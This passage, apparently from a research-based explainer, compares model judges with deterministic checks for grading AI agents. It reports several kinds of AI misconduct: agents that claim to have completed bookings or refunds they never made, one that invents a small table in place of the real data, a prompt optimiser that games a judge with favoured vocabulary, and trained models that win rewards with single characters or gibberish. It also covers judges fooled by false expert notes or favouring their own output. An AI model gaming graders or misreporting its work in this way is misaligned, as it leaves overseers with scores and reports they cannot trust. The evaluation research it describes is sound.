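In the formula, the judge's approval multiplies the odds that a run is good by t/f. If a judge passes good and bad runs equally often, the ratio is 1 and its approval is no evidence that a run is good, however confidently it is worded. The GPT-4o judge had a ratio of 6.35.

A judge can do much worse than that. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 62 runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They took the benchmark's own database check as the truth, and it counted 10 runs as successes and 52 as failures. A judge with general instructions passed 2 of the 10 successful runs and 9 of the 52 failed ones. It was only about 1.2 times as likely to pass a success as a failure, so its approval is very weak evidence that a run succeeded.

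Their method, RubricForge, tries to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions. A model sees runs that the judge got wrong, along with the correct labels, and proposes better rubrics. The method keeps the one that makes the judge agree most often with the labels on a separate set of runs. The new rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6 and left the number of good runs passed at 2, which gives a ratio of about 1.7. False passes fell by a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe this as over-crediting roughly half as often. The improvement comes from only three runs, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

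Those three runs do show how a judge comes to approve a failure. The general judge gave each of them at least 0.85 out of 1. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. In another, the agent described in detail how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the change. Both judges and the agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and dated model. Because a database check determined which runs had failed, the judge would also be counted wrong for passing a run like Run D, whose database difference was harmless.

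Larger judges made similar mistakes on the web tasks. In one run from *AgentRewardBench*, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the cereal but stopped before buying it, and the GPT-4o judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the product. In another run, an agent opened an item in the first row of a page but wrote in its reasoning that the item was in the second row, and the judge repeated that claim.

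Newer judges do better on narrower questions. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models an agent's output and a single requirement, and asked whether the output met it. The 2,458 pairs came from research reports and coding runs. Two groups of people labelled them independently, agreed on 90.4%, and then settled the rest. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1−f.

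Measured against the settled labels, the best model on research reports was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 94.7%, and the best on coding runs was GPT-5.4, with 89.4%. People scored 94.5% and 90.5%, so the best judges made about as many mistakes as a person. GPT-4o scored 85% on the web runs, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because one requirement is easier to judge than a whole run, and the researchers had removed ambiguous requirements.

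If mistakes split evenly between the two kinds, the ratio would be about 8 for the best coding judge and about 18 for the best research judge. With a ratio of 18 in the web example, 75% of disputed runs would be good when b is 44%, but only 17% when b is 3%. It can therefore be right to believe a much better judge over a poor check but not over a good one.

Judges with the same balanced accuracy can have very different ratios. A strict judge that passes 83% of good runs and 4% of bad ones has a balanced accuracy of 89.5% and a ratio of about 21. A lenient judge that passes 96% and 17% has the same balanced accuracy but a ratio below 6. A team that wants a judge whose approval can challenge a failed check should choose the strict one. Peng and colleagues found that judges did differ in strictness, but the differences changed with the type of task. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding runs, often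 treating an optional step as compulsory, and more permissive about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how many requirements it checks at once. Every model the researchers tested lost accuracy, often ten points or more, when one request asked about four or five requirements of a coding run. Coding runs averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), and the evidence for each requirement could be anywhere in them. A ratio from a test that asks one question at a time is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform when it receives the whole checklist.

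Two graders' agreement about which agents are best doesn't show how often either grader is wrong. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) graded 15 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 600 tasks in which other agents give false or outdated information. Code handled 35% of the required checks and a model judge handled the other 65%. The two kinds of check ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

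That is reassuring for anyone who only wants to compare models, but the code and the judge graded different requirements. The correlation shows that models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other. A judge could wrongly pass a tenth of every model's failures and leave the rankings almost unchanged. Lai and colleagues also found that other judge models produced nearly the same rankings, but they acknowledge that they didn't do a human study of the judge. Their results therefore don't show which grader to believe about a single run.

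### When the graders' errors go together

The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent once the true result is fixed. Among good runs, the judge must be as likely to pass the ones the check failed as the ones the check passed. This may not hold for real graders. If a customer's request is ambiguous, both graders may require $65 and wrongly fail an agent that pays $60. The judge would then pass fewer of the wrongly failed runs than t suggests, and a disputed run would be less likely to be good than the formula predicts. The opposite can happen when a check fails runs only for their wording, as in the Acadia case, because a judge will probably pass nearly all of them.

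An exact calculation would replace t and f with the judge's pass rates among runs that the check has failed. *AgentRewardBench* reports the graders' totals, which limit how much difference this could make. The judge passed 245 good runs and the rules passed only 165, so at least 80 of the judge's 245 must be disputed. The rules failed at most 130 good runs, so no more than 130 can be disputed. By the same reasoning, between 74 and 106 bad runs are disputed. The chance that a disputed run succeeded is therefore between 43% and 64%, however the graders' errors are related.

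The case for believing a reliable check is more robust. With b at 3%, at most 9 good runs and at least 74 bad ones would be disputed. Even in the case most favourable to the judge, a disputed run would have only an 11% chance of being good.

Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same judge helped, mainly by removing random variation, and that further votes changed little because they repeated the judge's consistent mistakes. Asking a different model may help more. Three of the best judges shared on average only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding runs, so approval from two of them should count for more than two approvals from one, but less than two fully independent approvals.

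### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far the two mistakes have counted equally, and the better verdict has been the one more likely to be right. Suppose instead that a false pass is c times as costly as a false fail. If a disputed run has a chance q of being good, passing it has an expected cost of c(1−q), and failing it has an expected cost of q. Passing is better when

q > c/(1+c).

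If a false pass and a false fail are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a false pass is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to 91%, and the web rules should prevail over the judge even though they are wrong in about half of the disputes. The judge would need a t/f ratio of about 60 to reach that threshold against the same rules. If it still passed 83% of good runs, it could pass at most 1.4% of bad ones.

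Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is usually the worse mistake, since it can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to a retry. That is sensible when a test decides whether to release an agent. In a comparison of models, a false fail can do more damage, as when the web rules placed Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. And if the test measures whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer, a false fail may hide that ability. If that makes a false fail twice as bad as a false pass, the threshold falls to 33%, and the judge's verdict should prevail in the web disputes.

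The error rates in these calculations also need to be measured again after developers train or select agents on the score, because that can make a grader's errors more common. The evaluator decides how serious each error is, and this can differ between checks on the same run.

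## What goes wrong when a model judge can overrule a failed check?

If a model judge can overrule a failed check, every failed run that it wrongly approves becomes a false pass. Error rates show how often this happens but not on which runs, and the mistakes are far from random. Judges tend to favour work that looks tidy, whose author claims success, that someone else has apparently approved or, in some cases, that they produced themselves. A simple check would often have found the fault in the work they wrongly approved.

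### A field report from production

Wahi describes such mistakes in detail, drawing on several months of running PROCTOR, his system for automatically improving agents' prompts. PROCTOR worked on ten suites of test cases. Nine covered legal and commercial document review, such as finding contract clauses that break a company's policy, and the tenth covered code quality in 54 software directories.

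In each round of PROCTOR, one model diagnoses why the agent failed some test cases, and an optimiser model drafts a small edit to the agent's prompt. Code checks the form of the edit, for example whether it adds too many examples. The Teacher, a model judge, then approves or rejects the edit. PROCTOR applies an approved edit, runs the suite again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen. It also uses separate judges to score much of the agents' work.

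The Teacher can't overrule a failed check and never sees an edit that has failed one, so the report has no direct record of a judge wrongly approving such an edit. But it does compare judges' verdicts with those of human experts, and these comparisons suggest what a judge would have approved if it could overrule checks.

### Leniency, severity and wording

One model judge, rating code from 1 to 5, gave a 4 to a library that had production passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. It praised the error handling as defensive. The judge also gave a 4 for robustness to a service that reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. It praised the service's conventional naming, while the human expert gave the service a 1.

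Wahi argues that the judge had examined the error handling and misjudged its value, so telling it to pay closer attention wouldn't have helped. Ordinary software tools could have found all three faults. A scanner for passwords and keys would probably have found the credentials, and a style checker can flag code that catches every error and ignores it. A load test that recorded memory use would have exposed the leak. These tools also raise false alarms, such as for a dummy password in a test file, so a team might want a judge to review their findings. But a judge that regards discarding errors as defensive programming would dismiss correct findings too.

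Judges can also misjudge which of two faults matters more. One contract had a 36-month initial term with automatic renewal, which exceeded the limit in the company's playbook. It also had a stray semicolon. The agent correctly reported the term as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not reporting the semicolon. Code that compared the term with the playbook's limit would have confirmed the agent's finding. This was a false fail, but the same misjudgment of severity could produce a false pass. In Run B of the refund example, where the agent pays before verifying the customer's identity, a judge might dismiss the late check as a formality because the customer turned out to be genuine.

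In a third case, the agent and the human reviewer agreed that a clause setting a revenue target was invalid, but for different reasons. The agent wrote that the contractor couldn't control the result, and the reviewer wrote that the clause belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. Wahi lists no deterministic remedy for the misjudged explanation. Code could have confirmed that the agent had found the right clause, but searching the explanation for the phrase would have repeated the judge's error.

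### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi tried giving the code-quality judge better instructions over six rounds, comparing its scores with reference scores for the 54 directories. The average error is the mean distance between the judge's score and the reference score on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
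| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the judge's instructions produced no measurable improvement. Rounds 3 and 5 told the judge to limit the score when it found particular faults, including the kind of memory leak that it had rated 4. In PROCTOR the judge could still ignore that instruction or fail to recognise the fault. If a separate tool detected the leak and code applied the limit, neither step would depend on the judge.

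The last round kept the same scoring criteria and changed only the order of the score and the reasons in the answer. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so its reasons can influence the score if it writes them first, but can only justify a score it has already written.

The improvement is plausible but small. Round 6 produced five more matches than round 5 and three more than the original instructions, and Wahi ran each version only once. Senior engineers scored 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with them supplied the other 39 reference scores, so most of the table measures agreement between two models. The final version matched the engineers on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but matched the reference scores on 51.9% of the full set. A team that tests its judge on the cases used to tune it will probably overrate the judge.

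### Approved changes that made agents worse

Over roughly fifty rounds of editing, PROCTOR reversed six edits that the Teacher had approved, because the pass rate fell when the suite ran again. After one of these edits, the rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi doesn't name the suite, but these figures would fit a drop from eight passes to three on the smallest one, which has nine cases.

The Teacher reads an edit without seeing its effect. An instruction can be clear, general and well written and still confuse the agent that has to follow it, so finding out required running the agent again. If the Teacher's approval had been final, all six edits would have stayed.

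The six reversals aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because Wahi doesn't report how many approved edits survived. Some reversals may also have been due to chance. Repeating an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case, but one case in a suite of nine is 11 percentage points. The pass rate that overruled the Teacher also depended partly on other model judges. In two of the contract suites a model judge decides whether each case passes, and in the seven compliance suites a model assesses the agent's explanation.

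The report is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur. It has one author, all the agents and judges came from one model family, and most suites have fewer than 20 cases. The system runs on private infrastructure, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. Wahi also warns against inferring the frequency of each failure from the examples, which he collected while pursuing other goals. Larger studies with other models are needed to show whether other judges fail in similar ways.

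### Judges that believe the agent

An agent may tell a customer that it has paid a refund when the database contains no payment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this a false success and looks for it in 9,876 runs of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the state check, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action. The share was almost half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect the system.

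Advani then asked five model judges whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With the full transcript, the judges scored between 0.48 and 0.58. The highest score under any instructions was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when the agent's last message was hidden. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification.

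Confident wording appears to have influenced the judges' scores. For three of the judges, failed runs that ended with a claim of success scored 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than failed runs in which the agent admitted it couldn't finish. This matters especially for upward overrides, where the judge would review only runs that had failed a check. If nearly half of those runs end in a confident false claim, a judge's accuracy on all runs will overstate its accuracy on the runs it can change to a pass.

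The check that catches a false success is a comparison with the database, which also supplied the labels in this study. The five judges, models from 2024 and 2025, couldn't query the database themselves.

Two of Advani's other headline results need careful interpretation. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, the best judge scored only 0.54, but that test compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted. A judge that correctly labelled both "not completed" would have no basis for ranking one above the other. Advani also reports that, when each flagged a tenth of the runs, a simple word-frequency classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found little more than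 a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of its sample.

Agents that report to each other make unsupported claims too. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) mechanically checked ten claims by agents that they had fixed something, and 40% of the claims about code changes failed. Ten claims are far too few for a reliable rate, but checking whether a file has changed takes almost no effort, and a judge that reads only the agent's claim can't do it.

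### Judges that defer to a stated verdict

A judge with access to the files and database can check an agent's claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects the judge from misleading text. Four judges with tools graded runs from five sets of tasks, first normally and then with a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Deterministic verifiers determined which verdicts were correct. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks.

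In one run the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted the records, examined a few and passed the run. When it was also given a note that the agent had failed, it made the same checks, found all 200 records and failed the run anyway, writing that it deferred to the expert. According to a model-based analysis, in most of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7), the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

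The note could also make a judge approve bad work. One task called for an analysis of a company database with about 240,000 current salaries, but the agent invented a table of 12 employees and analyzed that. Without the note, the judge made 30 tool calls, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. When told that an expert had found the work complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls and rated it 95%, mentioning the invented table as a minor concern. A state check that counted the employees covered by the analysis would have failed the work.

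On four of the five sets, the judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to approve bad work. The headline rates combine both errors, so they probably overstate the risk that a judge will wrongly overrule a failed check. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, however, false approval was more common. The note had about half as much effect in the agent's transcript as in the judge's instructions, so an agent's text may sway a judge less than a reviewer's comment does.

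Adding one line that warned Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced wrong reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced useful reversals, where the note corrected a mistaken verdict, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues attribute only about a third of the useful reversals to better investigation, so many of those lost were correct by luck. They also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, and an evaluator without that knowledge may write a less effective one.

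This is a problem for any scheme in which a judge reviews failed checks, because a judge that knows the check failed has already seen a verdict. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 reported more faults when the note attributed them to an automated checker. A judge that sees the check's result first might therefore defer to a wrong check in Run D, the kind of run in which it was supposed to overrule the check. Asking for the judge's verdict before showing it the result would avoid this.

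### Judges that grade their own work

Teams often use the same model as both agent and judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how this affects verdicts that code can check. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and then judged whether each program would pass particular tests. Running the tests showed whether each judgment was correct.

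The bias measure compares two false-pass rates:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) ÷ (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient towards all models. GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, the best result of the twelve judges, but its ratio was about 20. The ratio was about 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the same company, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several judges, including two of Google's Gemma models, showed no clear bias on this benchmark.

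A strong model's failures may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but the easiest group allowed no comparison for GPT-5. A model may also misread a problem in the same way when writing a program and when judging it. This could still explain part of the result without the model favouring its own work, although the effect on the final grade is the same.

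A high ratio can make a judge's approval much less informative. In an invented example, a judge passes 95% of good runs and wrongly passes 1% of other models' bad ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by 95. If it wrongly passes 20% of its own bad runs, the factor falls below 5. A judge can therefore be excellent on average but poor at reviewing one particular agent. In a test on simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On LiveCodeBench, running the program avoids the bias because it doesn't rely on a judge's opinion.

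### Verdicts that change on repetition

A judge may also reverse itself when nothing has changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times with its randomness set to zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 pairs, and the overall winner was the same in every repeat. On the other ten pairs, any two repeats gave conflicting verdicts about a third of the time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), another judge gave the same verdict again in 71 of 82 repeated judgments.

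Other results are more reassuring. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), agreement over five repeats never fell below 95.5%. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three newer models rescore 15 pieces of grading from Thai bar exams. Claude 4.6 Opus gave nearly identical scores each time, while the scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied. Switching judges can change more verdicts than rerunning the same judge. In Yagubyan's test, the two older models agreed with each other on 76% of items, less often than each agreed with itself.

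Even modest instability becomes a problem if one approval is enough to rescue a run and someone can ask again. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of approving a certain bad run on each attempt, independently. The chance of at least one approval in five attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A fixed number of attempts with a majority vote removes this loophole. A deterministic check doesn't have it.

A judge can also reach the same verdict repeatedly for different reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had judges assess the output of two simulated human-resources tools many times. More than 99% of the verdicts agreed, but for rules about counting words, the reasons matched as little as 19% of the time because the judge reported different counts. Such differences can be harmless. For example, if a judge counts 155 words on one attempt and 160 on the next, it may still be right both times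 that the text is under a 200-word limit. But neither count would justify overruling code that had counted 205. Shergadwala recommends using code for everything it can verify and judges for meaning.

### How far the case for judges goes

Wahi keeps the Teacher, a model judge, because some questions depend on meaning that no rule captures, and this is the best argument for giving judges authority. For example, an edit to an agent's prompt might set a maximum length for contracts. The limit will help with new contracts if it comes from a professional standard, but if the optimiser inferred it from three failed test cases, it may be useless outside them. The text can be identical in both cases, so code that reads it can't tell them apart, but a judge that understands the field might.

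This is a good reason to let a judge decide questions that no check covers, and to let it fail a run like Run C, where the agent makes a false promise. It is a weaker reason to let the judge turn a fail into a pass. In Run B the refund came before the identity check, and the judge can't change that order by understanding the conversation. In Run D, however, the check required the word "resolved" as evidence that the agent had settled the case. The question there was what the agent's words meant, so a judge that recognises "closed" as equivalent can help.

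Judges with tools have a stronger claim to overrule a failed check than judges that only read transcripts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* attributes many failures to missing evidence, such as files and database records that the judge never saw. Looking these up would address much of Advani's evidence, though not the deference that Brown and colleagues found. A judge that uses its evidence well should usually agree with a correct check, since both would read the same records. Its remaining disagreements would be more likely to result from faulty checks.

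Newer judges are better on average, and Peng and colleagues found that the best now match people on single, clearly stated requirements. But average accuracy doesn't settle whether a judge should overrule a failed check. GPT-5 had both the highest accuracy and the strongest self-preference in its test, and Opus 4.7 was no better at resisting false notes than less capable judges. A team would need to know how often its judge is right about the runs that a particular check has failed.

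The experiments on false successes, misleading notes and self-preference are good evidence against letting a judge overrule a sound check. They don't measure how often a judge would be right to overrule a faulty one. All three take the deterministic result as the truth, so they would mark a judge wrong for correctly overruling a faulty check.

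## What changes when agents are trained or selected on the score?

Teams use grades to choose as well as to measure. They may keep the best of many attempts, keep the prompt that scores highest, or train the agent to produce more of whatever passed. Each of these searches favours runs that pass, including those that pass only because the grader made a mistake. A longer search is more likely to find such mistakes, so a grader that is accurate enough to measure an agent can still be too inaccurate for selection or training.

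### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts at a task are bad but pass the check. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass among N attempts is

1 − 0.98ᴺ,

which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred.

The harm depends on how many good attempts also pass. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator keeps the first passing attempt at each of 100 tasks. Half of the agent's attempts succeed and pass on 50 of the tasks, and none succeed on the other 50. The 2% applies to every task.

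| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks recorded as solved | False passes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 2 (7%) |
| 10 | 59 | 11 (19%) |
| 100 | 93 | 45 (49%) |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows. The agent solves nearly all the tasks it can do within ten attempts, so almost every later pass is false.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern on programming problems graded by human-written tests. The false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts, mainly because of problems with poor tests. An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves suspicion, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) argues. If a check passes every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, 2% of passes are false when half the attempts are correct, but 66% are false when one in a hundred is correct.

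*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a selector that picks at random among the attempts that pass. Let g be the share of attempts that are good and pass, and w the share that are bad and pass. The chance of ending with a good attempt is

[g/(g+w)] × [1 − (1−g−w)ᴺ].

If an agent stops at the first attempt that passes the check, false passes matter little in a short search but more in a long one. Let g be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and w the chance that it is wrong and passes. With g at 4% and w at 2%, the agent has a 31% chance of ending with a correct solution within ten attempts, compared with 34% if the check had no false passes. Within a hundred attempts, the chance is 67%, compared with 98%. However long the search, the chance of success can't exceed g/(g+w).

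*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how grader errors affect accuracy on school maths questions. A small model answered 21% correctly with one attempt. Using a perfect grader to choose among 32 attempts raised this to 77%, but reversing a random 10% of the grader's verdicts reduced it to 53%. Reversing 30% reduced it to 29%, well below the 46% from taking the most common answer, which needs no grader.

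### Tests, a model judge, or both

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing among 26 candidate patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt by their coding agent solved 34.4% of the problems. For 64.4% of the problems, at least one of the 26 patches was correct, which is the most any selector could achieve.

Choosing patches by running tests solved 43.7% of the tasks. Some tests came with the software and another model wrote the rest, so the verdicts were repeatable, but a model had decided much of what to test. Choosing patches with a model judge, trained to predict from the patch and the transcript whether the patch was correct, solved 42.8%. Combining the tests and the judge solved 51.0%.

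The combination did better because the two graders had different weaknesses. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the model-written tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones, which left many ties. A few problems had tests that passed wrong patches and failed right ones. The judge could break ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its work. When it approved one wrong run, it gave most weight to passages where the agent wrote that its fix worked.

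In the combined method, the judge first shortlisted the patches it rated highest. The method then removed the patches that did worst on tests of existing behaviour and ranked the rest by how many of the model-written tests they passed. It added the judge's score, which ran from 0 to 1, only to break ties. The judge could therefore eliminate a patch that did well on the tests, but it could not raise a shortlisted patch above one that passed more of the model-written tests. Without the shortlist, the method still solved 49.8%, so most of the gain came from combining the test ranking with the judge's tie-breaks.

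These comparisons used the same patches, so the differences come from the selectors. But Jain and colleagues had not trained the agent against either grader, and 26 attempts is a fairly short search.

### A prompt rewritten in the judge's vocabulary

A search over prompts can find a judge's weakness without anyone pointing it out. In PROCTOR, the prompt-improvement system described earlier, one judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's. Wahi reports that the optimiser model rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

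Wahi treats the whole gain as camouflage. Some of it may instead have come from correcting false fails, since PROCTOR's judges had also rejected sound explanations that lacked an expected phrase. Either way, the score rose by 57 points while the agent got no better at finding defects.

Testing on cases held out of the search may not reveal this. On PROCTOR's largest suite, another round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. The similar gains are fair evidence that the prompt was not simply tailored to the training cases. But if the same judge grades both groups, a preamble that it favours will raise both scores. Wahi's evidence against the preamble came from a separate measure, the agent's precision in finding defects.

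The judge can also overfit the cases used to tune it. Wahi's code-quality judge matched 80% of the scores on the 15 directories used for tuning. It matched 51.9% on all 54 directories, which implies 16 matches on the other 39, or 41%. The gap may partly reflect the change from engineers' scores to a model's.

### What training does with a false pass

Reinforcement learning can apply this pressure over hundreds of rounds. The model attempts each task several times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the strength of the push on each attempt is

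(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a push of +1 and each fail gets −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a lone false pass on a task the model can't yet do gets a very strong push. False fails do harm when they leave all eight attempts marked as failures, because every push is then zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

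Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied both errors in mathematics. They first ran three rule-based programs on stored answers and compared the verdicts with GPT-4o's labels, which agreed closely with people's. About 99% or more of the answers the programs passed were correct. The simplest program recognised 86% of a strong model's correct answers, and the other two recognised 92% and 93%. They missed 45°, for example, because the reference answer gave the same angle as π/4.

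Huang and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter model, using one of the better programs as the grader. In some runs they added a small model judge that saw only the answers the program had failed, so it could only change fails to passes. With a general-purpose judge, the average score on six maths tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

They next fine-tuned that judge for verification. On stored answers that the rule had marked wrong, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But it did worse in training. After about 450 rounds, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to reply with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish, and the judge passed these replies.

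The same thing happened with other training data. The table compares this judge with general-verifier, a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned.

| Grader used in training | Maths tests, first dataset | Maths tests, second dataset | Science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
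| Rule, then the newly fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The maths scores come from each run's best point, so they understate the later collapse. The science results show that letting a judge change a rule's fail to a pass can help or harm training. The science rule recognised only 47% of correct answers. One judge added 3.6 points, while the other left the model slightly worse than before training.

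### Judges that pass an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness after one of their training runs collapsed. The model had begun to reply with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. They then tested a range of judges on questions from five datasets, using ten such replies, including a lone colon and a blank space. None contained an answer, so every pass was false.

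| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Worst reply and dataset | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |

An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. A team that tested Qwen2.5-72B only on ordinary answers would have had little reason to distrust it. These judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but good agreement with people would not show that they are.

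The rates also depend on the judge's instructions. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Huang and colleagues found the same judge much harder to fool with similar tricks, possibly because their instructions for general-purpose judges omitted the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

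Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average share of empty replies that Qwen2.5-72B passed to 50.9%, but raised the share for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Targeted training worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting small judge passed 0.1% of the empty replies on average and agreed with people as closely as GPT-4o did.

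### What a small judge can recover

The best case for letting a model judge change a rule's fail to a pass comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 answers that a rule had failed on a large set of maths problems and asked two language models to regrade them. Both models considered 38.5% of these failed answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of the answers they accepted found only one mistake.

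During training, half of the questions had no passing attempt under the rule-based check, compared with 35% when language models graded the answers. On 15% of the questions, then, the model had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it because the rule rejected it. Xu and colleagues therefore trained TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, and used it only when the rule rejected an answer.

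Adding TinyV raised the trained model's score from 58.6% to 68.7% on a new benchmark of answers that are hard to verify, which a language model graded. The average over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. But on the other three, which a rule graded, the average rose by only about 0.2 points, and the score on one of them, the AMC maths contest, fell slightly. A second model trained in the same way gained about 1.6 points on the rule-graded benchmarks.

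The rule may understate these gains by marking correct answers wrong, as it did in training. However, Xu and colleagues chose training questions on which the rule was known to make this mistake, which favours TinyV. Their results support using a small judge to correct a poor rule's mistakes, but are weaker evidence for adding one to a good rule.

### Which mistakes will training find?

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a simple condition for learning from an imperfect grader. It defines

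J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate.

Training shifts the agent toward correct answers if J is positive, though errors slow the learning, and toward wrong answers if J is negative. In the web study discussed earlier, J was 0.52 for the coded rules and 0.70 for the GPT-4o judge, so on this measure the judge would be the better reward.

That conclusion holds only if the error rates stay the same while the model changes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that studies with random grading errors find that training tolerates them, whereas real graders repeat their mistakes on particular tasks. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B passed an answer containing only the word "Solution" on about 90% of school maths questions. As the model being trained gives that answer more often, the judge's overall false-pass rate moves towards 90%, whatever it was at the start.

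A check that accepts a narrower range of wrong answers can be worse for training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with checks that also accepted wrong numbers close to the right answer. Halving the accepted range, so that it lay on only one side of the right answer, led to worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model towards answers too high or too low.

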